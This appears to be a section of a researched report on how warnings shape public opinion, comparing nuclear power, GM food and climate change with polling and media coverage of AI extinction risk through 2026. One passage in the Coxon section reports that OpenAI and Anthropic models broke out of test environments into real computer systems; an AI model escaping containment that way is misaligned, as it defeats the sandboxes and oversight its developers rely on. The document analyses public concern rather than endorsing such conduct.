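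Other opinions hardly moved. A week after the accident, 67 per cent of people called nuclear plants very or somewhat safe, compared with 64 per cent the previous October. By that October, before either the film or the accident, most people had already turned against having a plant in their own community. Resources also found that the level of opposition could change by 40 points depending on how much pollsters said about safety, so no single figure from this period is very reliable.

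The same news had different effects abroad. Opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden but hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*. In France it may even have fallen, although 76 per cent of the French thought the accident was serious or worse.

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was the worst reactor accident in history, but its effect on American opinion is harder to determine. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa wrote that Three Mile Island had left Americans undecided and that Chernobyl turned a large majority against building more plants. By March 1999, 60 per cent were opposed and 26 per cent in favour. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that Rosa's long series of polls showed opposition growing in the early 1980s, with little effect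 from Chernobyl. Rosa connected much of that growth with the arrival of new nuclear weapons in Europe. If so, the freeze movement's years of warnings about nuclear weapons may have done more than Chernobyl to turn people against nuclear power.

Attitudes then softened. *Public Opinion 2026* (2026), from Bisconti Research, a pollster with links to the industry, puts support for nuclear energy at 77 per cent. Its favourable and unfavourable answers add up to 100 per cent, with nobody undecided, and it asked about nuclear energy in general, whereas Rosa's figures concern new plants. The wording matters: another 1999 poll, described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, found that 45 per cent supported using nuclear energy. Even so, the hostility seems to have lasted for decades and then largely gone away.

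Rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity had already made new nuclear plants a poor investment in the United States before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Rosa points out that nobody had ordered a reactor there since 1978, the year before the accident. Public fear had a clearer effect on safety rules, which regulators tightened after the accident, than on the industry's decline.

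*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* considers what might follow a "warning shot", an accident in which AI visibly does serious damage short of catastrophe. It proposes influencing the media beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction, so that people will already have a way to understand the event. The silence about the Detroit reactor supports this idea. *The China Syndrome* supports it less than it seems to, because the film's ideas had been circulating for years.

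### Genetically modified food in Europe

In February 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée made from genetically modified tomatoes, and labelled it as such. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well. By the end of 1999 it was no longer on the shelves, although no buyer was known to have been harmed.

The month after the purée went on sale, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. Later that year, American soya reached European ports with genetically modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not tell which they were eating. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the soya. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that rats fed on modified potatoes had grown poorly. The Royal Society later judged the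 experiments flawed, but by then the *Daily Mail* and other newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food".

The public case against genetically modified food was that it was unnatural, that foreign companies gave shoppers no choice, and that officials had been wrong before. In *Worlds Apart?* (1999), George Gaskell and colleagues compared opinion in Europe and the United States and linked Europeans' greater hostility to heavier press coverage and weaker trust in regulators. Knowledge of biology was poor on both continents. In 1996 only about a third of Europeans rejected the statement that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do.

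Most specialists did not share the public's fear of eating these crops. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of research it had funded, involving more than 500 groups, and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. The same year, a Europe-wide survey for the Commission found that opponents of modified food outnumbered supporters three to one. Scientists did disagree about the effects of particular crops on wildlife and weeds, and people had reasons unrelated to safety for disliking the seed companies, but there was little evidence that eating the crops would poison anyone.

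Public concern about genetically modified crops led the European Union to change its rules. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the Union had laws on labelling and tracing. The Union approved no new modified crop between late 1998 and 2004. Since then it has required a label on any food in which more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient is modified. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but the labelling laws stayed. In 2015 the Union also let member states ban the growing of modified crops without having to show that they were dangerous, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory.

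These rules are still in force, but much of the worry has faded. In 2010, 66 per cent of Europeans said genetically modified ingredients worried them. In 2019, only 27 per cent picked them out as a concern, although the two surveys asked the question differently.

Public fear had more effect on law here than in the other cases, partly because people could act on it easily. Shoppers could buy a different tin, and few gave up anything they wanted, since the early crops had been designed to help farmers rather than shoppers. Supermarkets competed to remove modified ingredients, and a handful of governments were enough to hold up approvals for the whole Union.

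This example could encourage an AI campaigner, because it shows that the public can win strict rules against a powerful industry without the support of most experts. It should also make the campaigner uncomfortable, because the AI companies' defenders say that fear of extinction is another panic of the same kind. The rules also addressed people's worries about what was in their food, rather than the dangers that specialists ranked highest.

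### Climate change

*An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary released in May 2006, is built around a slide lecture by Al Gore, the 2000 Democratic presidential candidate. Gore presented climate change as a planetary emergency and a moral test. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film as another example of drawing public attention to an issue.

Jessica Nolan (2010) found that people who saw *An Inconvenient Truth* knew more about global warming afterwards, were more concerned about it, and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. When Nolan followed up a month later, that willingness had led to little action. *The Al Gore Effect* (Grant Jacobsen, 2011) compared purchases of carbon offsets, which pay for cuts in emissions elsewhere, in places within ten miles of a cinema that showed the film and in places further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50 per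 cent in the nearer places relative to the others. There was some evidence that these buyers did not buy again a year later.

Offset buyers are a small and unusual group. In January 2007, shortly before the film won an Academy Award, the Pew Research Center asked Americans about 23 possible government priorities, and global warming ranked near the bottom.

Meanwhile Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagreed about global warming. In 1997 roughly half of each party told Gallup that its effects had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The gap began to open after the Clinton administration signed up to the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. That was years before Gore's film, though many people blame him for the split.

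Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula make a more careful version of the charge in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). They analysed decades of news coverage of climate change and found that messages from Democratic politicians were much more common than messages from Republican sceptics, and that Republican doubts tended to grow after Democrats had been prominent in the news. Republicans may have been reacting against the position they saw Democratic politicians take. The timing doesn't prove this, because fossil fuel companies were paying to spread doubt over the same period, and after 2008 a recession gave people other worries.

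Republican leaders gradually stopped supporting action on climate change. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, proposed a limit on emissions. A bill to create one passed the House of Representatives in 2009 with eight Republican votes but failed to pass the Senate. No Republican voted for the large climate law that Congress passed in 2022, and a Republican Congress repealed much of it in 2025.

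Concern about climate change lasted, unlike the burst of attention after *The Day After*. Once a party adopts an issue, its politicians keep talking about it after newspapers stop covering it. But the other party then has a reason to undo whatever they achieve.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

If *The Day After* did mobilise people against a threat to their existence, it is evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that warnings of extinction do not work. They answer that people could imagine nuclear war in 1983. Everybody had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people in Europe and Asia remembered bombed cities. Nobody has comparable memories of AI. *The Terminator* gives people an image of machines taking over, but it also makes the idea seem like the plot of an action film.

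The studies did not find the success that this plausible argument tries to explain. More than half of Americans alive in 1983 had been born after the war, and few of the rest had seen a bombed city. In a telephone survey by Fiske's team, people's descriptions of nuclear war had about twice as much abstract content as concrete. They mentioned ruined buildings more than injured people. They put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three and did not expect to survive it, yet most seldom worried and did nothing. Being able to picture a disaster was apparently not enough to make most people worry often or act. If Fiske is right about what sets activists apart, people who worry about AI will also need to believe they can do something about it before they act.

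AI has some advantages over earlier dangers as a subject for campaigners. Nuclear reactors make news when they fail, while a steady stream of new products keeps AI in public view. The heads of several AI companies have also signed a statement that AI could kill everyone, and no maker of reactors or genetically modified seeds made such a statement about its own product.

Refusing AI is harder than buying a different tin of tomatoes, though. Many people find chatbots useful, some have to use AI at work, and avoiding it at home would not stop a company from training a more dangerous system. Campaigners who want to copy the European campaign would need to find something else that ordinary people can refuse. Data centres may be the closest example so far, because a town can sometimes block one.

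## How worried is the public about AI, and how has that changed?

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, and the share has grown since 2021. The share who fear that AI could end humanity is harder to measure. Polls in 2026 put it at 27, 45 or 73 per cent, and another found that 41 per cent feared some technology would end humanity. The pollsters asked different questions, so these results don't contradict each other.

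### What the polls asked

The lowest figure comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument. In late May and early June, 27 per cent said AI was likely to cause human extinction, though few of them ranked AI among their top two issues. The extinction question measures how likely people think extinction is, so it misses many people whom campaigners would count as worried. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent and is very worried about it should still answer that extinction is unlikely.

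In a survey of 2,177 Americans by the British polling company YouGov in February and March 2026, 41 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. The question did not mention AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. When YouGov (2026) asked about AI by name a month later, 45 per cent were concerned (18 per cent very and 27 per cent somewhat).

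AI is a technology, so the figure for AI should not be the higher of the two. The difference is small enough to be chance, but YouGov found something similar in April 2023, when 43 per cent of Americans were concerned about the human race ending from any cause and 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov called this the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

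The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. One person may mean that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, while another may mean only that it would be terrible if it did. A poll that counts both as "concerned" cannot show how many people believe the danger is real.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's wording is easier to agree with than YouGov's, because a threat to survival need not end in extinction and many things "could potentially" happen.

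The polling method probably raised Quinnipiac's figure too. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, and only about 2 per cent gave no answer. YouGov's online form offers "not sure", which 18 per cent chose. If those people had divided the same way as everyone else, YouGov's 45 per cent would have been about 54 per cent, closing a third of the gap with Quinnipiac. Some of the rest may be a real change in opinion, since Quinnipiac's poll followed a month of public warnings about AI.

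Concern about AI looks much smaller when people have to choose among several dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16 per cent chose AI or robots, compared with 55 per cent for nuclear war, 34 per cent for climate change, 26 per cent for a pandemic and 22 per cent for an asteroid. Two months earlier, 43 per cent had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

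Quite a few people will apparently express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster mentions, so a figure of 45 per cent for AI is weaker evidence of public worry than it seems. In 2023, a quarter of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity. In the 2025 poll, which asked people to pick from a list, only 2 per cent picked aliens.

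Offering a middle option can change poll results just as much. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 per cent said this about society in general, but Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent chose that answer.

Smaller changes in wording matter less than one might expect. Critics complained that YouGov's first extinction poll, in April 2023, had made people gloomy by first mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a new poll without that introduction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. One in ten did, but the share who were concerned was still 46 per cent.

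The same poll randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57 per cent when the question gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60 per cent when it also gave their critics' reply. The last result might encourage campaigners, although people would hear much stronger opposition from an industry with an advertising budget than from one sentence in a poll.

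### The same questions over time

Most surveys measure opinion about AI at a single point in time, and the statistics site Our World in Data says comparable long-run figures are rare. YouGov asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and this is one of the few survey questions that cover the whole period since campaigners turned to the public.

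YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 American adults this question on 3 April 2023 and repeated it that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports the results for 2025.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November and December 2024 | 36% |
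| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March and April 2026 | 45% |

The later polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so a change of two or three points means little, but the drop to 36 per cent and the recovery afterwards are too large to be due to chance. By the spring of 2026, concern was back where it had been three years earlier, although campaigners had spent those years publishing books, making videos and buying advertisements. Concern might have fallen further without that work.

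The starting point may also have been unusually high, because more than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed a widely reported open letter calling for a pause in AI development. If the letter frightened people, the later fall would resemble the fading interest in nuclear war after *The Day After*. YouGov has no result from before the letter, so it is impossible to tell whether it did.

Other repeated survey questions measure general attitudes to AI rather than fear of extinction. The longest series is in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

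| Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in June 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov and YouGov) | 34% in December 2024, 40% in March 2025, 47% in June 2025, 46% in April 2026 |
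| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University and Quinnipiac University) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |

Pew's figure jumped between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public, and has barely changed since. The other three pollsters found that opinion turned against AI in 2025 or early 2026. Gallup's rise from 31 to 39 per cent only reversed an earlier fall from 40 per cent in 2023, so a campaigner who quotes the rise should also mention the 2023 figure.

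Pew's overall average has stayed steady, but views within age groups have changed considerably. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 per cent, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Gallup also found that the share of people under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 47 per cent in 2026.

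General unease about AI doesn't reliably predict fear that it will cause extinction. In 2023, older Americans were more likely than young ones to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. But 60 per cent of people under 30 told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Young people were also more worried about the end of the human race in general, so this age gap may not have had much to do with AI.

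In the same 2023 poll, 63 per cent of frequent AI users were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used AI. Finding AI useful does not seem to stop people from fearing it, though frequent users may simply have been younger. Frequent users were no more worried than non-users about nuclear weapons, which suggests that they were not just more anxious in general.

Worry about jobs has risen more consistently. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Pew and Gallup also recorded increases, to 71 per cent when Pew asked about the next twenty years and 79 per cent when Gallup asked about the next ten.

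Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut because of AI was 35 per cent in July 2023 and 36 per cent in April 2026. But in Quinnipiac's polls, the share of workers concerned that AI would make their jobs obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent.

The public does not seem to expect AI to change much in the next decade. In April 2026, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at various tasks, and how it would compare in ten years. For scientific research, 26 per cent thought AI was already better, and 28 per cent thought it would be better in ten years. For creating software, the figures were 34 and 37 per cent.

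Many of the 45 per cent who worry about extinction may therefore be thinking of something other than superintelligence, perhaps weapons or a film they have seen. So a campaigner can't assume that they already accept the argument that superintelligence could cause extinction.

### Misuse or machines acting on their own?

In a September poll, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so on their own. Fifty-two per cent worried more about people using AI, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents. Another 12 per cent had no opinion, and 2 per cent said unprompted that AI would not harm humanity.

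Someone who chose misuse may still fear losing control of AI, since respondents only had to say which was worse. A third of the public chose autonomous AI, which is striking because the idea belonged mostly to science fiction until recently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Still, the result suggests that most people find it easier to believe that someone will use AI to do harm than that humans will lose control of it. Ruthenis's proposal to ask who would control a superintelligence would suit these people, though it would not prepare them for a loss of control.

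In YouGov's April poll, 18 per cent of Americans were very concerned about the end of the human race, far fewer than were very concerned about misleading fake videos and recordings (63 per cent), privacy (54 per cent) or jobs (45 per cent). 57 per cent were very concerned about a decline in human oversight of decisions, the item closest to loss of control, but that phrase could describe an insurance company letting a computer reject claims as well as a machine that nobody can switch off.

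### Did the warnings of September 2026 change opinion?

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. If such warnings change minds, polls taken before and after that month should differ. Only Quinnipiac's question about daily life kept the same wording. In March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life, and in September 53 per cent did. The share expecting more good was 34 per cent both times.

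The difference is well within the margin of error, so the warnings had no detectable effect on this measure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can become more afraid of a rogue AI without changing their minds about whether chatbots will improve their daily lives. The two polls were also six months apart, so opinion could have improved over the summer and then worsened again.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI. In its September poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The difference doesn't show that concern fell, because the March question covered every possible worry about AI. The share who were "very concerned" was 38 per cent in both polls, although the September question was about something much more extreme.

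YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reached a different conclusion from Quinnipiac. It reports a poll for The Economist on 18 to 21 September that asked people how serious the risks of AI were. That question is closer to the subject of the warnings than Quinnipiac's question about daily life, so both pollsters could be right if the warnings made AI seem more dangerous without making it seem less useful.

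YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that concern about extinction rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, and stayed at about 45 per cent among conservatives. The increase could have come at any time in those three years, so the poll is not good evidence that the warnings caused it.

Pew's and Gallup's latest polls both came before September, so they can't show the effect of the warnings, but they can serve as a baseline for later polls. They show that much of the public was already hostile to AI. The largest increases in negative opinion that YouGov and Quinnipiac recorded also came before the spring of 2026.

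The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. They found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right, and people under 30 were more worried than those over 60 (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

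About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This does not mean that eight in ten fear a loss of control, since people can support a precaution without expecting the harm it is meant to prevent.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 77 per cent wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, compared with the 64 per cent who told AP-NORC that development was too fast. Given four options, 47 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. These polls were taken after the warnings, but none of the questions has an earlier result to compare with, so we can't tell whether the warnings changed what people wanted.

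### Britain and other countries

British opinion seems to have moved in a similar direction, although the evidence is thinner. For six years, YouGov (2023) had tracked what Britons saw as the top threats to human survival. In 2023, the share who named AI suddenly rose by ten points. ChatGPT had recently been released, and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had been in the headlines, so the poll cannot separate their effects.

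YouGov published the poll *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in the week of the September 2026 warnings. Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) reported a similar finding the same month. It previewed a large international survey due out at the end of September. The interviews for that survey had probably taken place before the warnings, so anxiety may already have been rising.

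*New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the largest AI companies. In the United States, 74 per cent told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, and their worries centre on privacy and trust.

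People in some other countries are much less worried. For its 2025 report *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew asked people in 25 countries its question about concern and excitement. In Italy, as in the United States, 50 per cent were more concerned than excited, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea and a median of 34 per cent across all 25 countries. South Koreans are familiar with advanced technology, so familiarity alone does not make people fearful. However, Pew asked about AI in daily life rather than extinction, and the American results by age show that the two fears need not go together.

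## What happens when newspapers, television and film carry the warning?

Newspapers and broadcasters report events, and no AI takeover has happened yet. So journalists usually write about extinction risk only when somebody does something about it, such as signing a statement, publishing a book or leaving a job. Nearly all the big stories since 2023 began this way, and in most of them the person giving the warning had helped to build the technology.

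### Why warnings make good stories

Reporters relied on the industry for news about AI long before ChatGPT. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of the British media in which nearly 60 per cent of articles about AI followed a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Reporters might therefore have called an engineer who fears the product anyway, and the engineer's warning would be much more surprising than the usual company news.

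Alarming stories also attract readers. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which is hostile to such stories, gives examples from 2023. A Guardian journalist reported that an article on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases. The investor Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. These figures measure readership, which may have little to do with what readers come to believe.

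Danger was still a small part of the coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) classified the language of AI news by the kind of situation it described, and found that the share about danger, including crime and deception, rose from 1.76 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 2.19 per cent afterwards. Another study, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, examined three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. It found less hype than critics had assumed, but the newspapers often treated the advance of AI as inevitable. This is a problem for campaigners, because readers who think nobody can stop AI have little reason to demand a law against it.

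### From the open letters to the boardroom

The first big story was the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It had famous signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and its demand was short enough to fit in a headline. Within days, Yudkowsky argued in TIME that six months was far too little, which gave reporters a disagreement to cover as well.

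Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He told The New York Times that he had once thought human-level AI was decades away but no longer did. Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He was harder to dismiss than most campaigners because he was warning about his own life's work.

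The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement at the end of the same month. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called it a "coming out" for industry leaders who had kept their worries private, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The press disagreed about how to take the statement, as that headline suggests. CNN (2023) opened its media newsletter with the words "Human extinction" and told readers to stop and think about them. The Columbia Journalism Review suggested that if experts were debating whether AI threatened humanity's existence, reporters might have to get used to covering it on those terms. In June, TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted.

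Trippenbach and colleagues consider the statement the most successful attempt so far to win media attention for extinction risk, but they see little strong evidence that such attention had much effect on the public. YouGov's polls support this view, since concern about AI ending the human race was no higher that November than in April, before Hinton's interviews and the statement.

That November OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days he was back. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, so this could have been a story about whether anyone can restrain an AI company. Lichtenberg thinks much of the public took it for an internal corporate matter. Reporters had little choice but to present it that way, because the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and described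 no danger. They could report that a founder had been deposed, that staff had revolted and that Microsoft, an investor, was anxious. Conflict can put an AI company on the front page, but readers will not learn about extinction risk from the coverage unless someone involved mentions it.

Two senior OpenAI researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. In a post that about 6.1 million people saw, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

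### A bestseller

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title states the book's central claim, so interviewers and reviewers repeated that claim whenever they named the book, even when they meant to attack it.

Many people attacked the book. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that The New York Times Book Review compared it to Scientology. His own review in The Times Literary Supplement was kinder. He valued the book as a call to take the risks seriously but found its account of how AI would kill everyone weak. His objection matters because he often criticises the AI industry and argued on CNBC in 2023 for the six-month pause.

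The book sold well, but YouGov's measure of concern about extinction hardly changed between June 2025 and spring 2026. Even a bestseller reaches only a small fraction of adults, so a national poll could miss a large effect on its readers.

People in the industry have also blamed such writing for violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers". A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed the book, so he had probably read it, but that doesn't show that the book made him do anything.

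### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when engineers feed a model enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

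Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. It would be safer to call this 100 million views, since X counts views and one person can account for several. By 13 September the thread had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

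The Wall Street Journal was the first to report Coxon's comments, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. The next day, PBS News Hour ran a seven-minute segment, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), in which a Wall Street Journal reporter explained the story. Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN.

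Several Anthropic staff confirmed what Coxon had written, whereas a company whose employee leaves in this way would normally deny the charge or keep quiet. Anthropic itself did not answer the Associated Press at first. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for superintelligence. His post had 37 million views. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", while publishing a plan to carry on building.

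Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with the message that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million views in two days. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023.

Lichtenberg's main explanation for the difference is that the public had turned against data centres since Hinton spoke out in 2023, so Coxon was addressing people who were already angry with the industry. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a letter signed in July 2026, when the public was almost as angry, made much less of an impression than Coxon's resignation. In the letter, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

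The wording may account for some of that. "Deliberately pacing" is vague, but it is easy to understand that a man has left his job because he thinks his colleagues' work might kill people. The claim was also easier to believe because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced over the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. An accident of timing can start a cascade, which can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore no evidence that Coxon was right, or even that he was more persuasive than Sharma.

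The story soon spread beyond the technology pages. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), describes Molly Kinder, a mother of three who read the warnings just after dropping her children at school in Washington. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said. Kinder is not a typical parent, since she runs an organisation that studies AI's effect on jobs. But people who never read about software might finish an article like this. The September polls could not separate the effect of Coxon's posts on the wider public from the effect of everything else that happened that month.

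Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon had failed to answer the essential question of what people should do, and that such posts leave the public anxious. Research on *The Day After* gives this complaint some support, because the film made viewers think more about nuclear war but weakened their belief that they could help prevent it.

### Which articles and videos moved people?

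The Existential Risk Observatory has tested real news items on readers and viewers. For its first study, in December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Ten groups of 50 each read or watched one item, such as an explanation in Vox, an opinion piece in The Washington Post or a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

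Before and after seeing the media warning about AI, participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would be the cause. Georgiadis counted someone as more aware if AI appeared on their list for the first time or moved up it.

The Existential Risk Observatory reported that, on average, 40 per cent of participants became more aware of AI risk, ranging from 26 to 64 per cent depending on the article or video. Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos did somewhat better than articles, although participants trusted mainstream outlets more than YouTube channels.

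The study had no comparison group, and participants who had just watched a report about AI causing human extinction could guess why they were being asked what might cause it. The results show at least that people understood the message and could repeat it a few minutes later. Georgiadis did not test how long the effect lasted, though she cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

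In a comment on Otto's *Paper Summary* (2023), Peter Wildeford warned that people on Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Vasco Grilo objected that the study counted a drop in someone's estimate as no change, which makes any item look more effective than it was.

They also disagreed about why a CNN clip on Stephen Hawking's fears had done so well. Geoffrey Miller thought the reason was Hawking's reputation as a genius who stood outside politics. Jakub Kraus replied that most of the clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, and that a CNBC article about Hawking had not done especially well. Comparing whole news items can't show why the clip did well, because the items differ in too many ways at once.

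In the second study, in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven items on 350 Americans, again with 50 for each. 52 per cent of participants became more aware after an article in The Economist, 48 per cent after Yudkowsky's TIME article or the items from CNN and CNBC, and around 30 per cent after either of two items from Fox News. The Observatory also measured how participants' estimates of the chance of extinction changed, and how concerned they were on a scale from 0 to 10.

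| Item | Average rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Average rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| TIME article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC interview with Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, "How to stop AI going rogue" | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video of the White House responding to concerns | about 8 | 0.7 |
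| TIME article by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on Hinton | about 4 | 0.9 |

The group concluded that trusted outlets work best. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME, compared with 55 and 62 per cent in the two Fox News groups. But trust can't explain why Yudkowsky's article raised estimates by 11 points and Barten and Yampolskiy's by only 4, because both appeared in TIME. Yudkowsky's article, which called for shutting everything down, may have been more alarming. Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory, which deserves credit for publishing a result in which his article came joint last.

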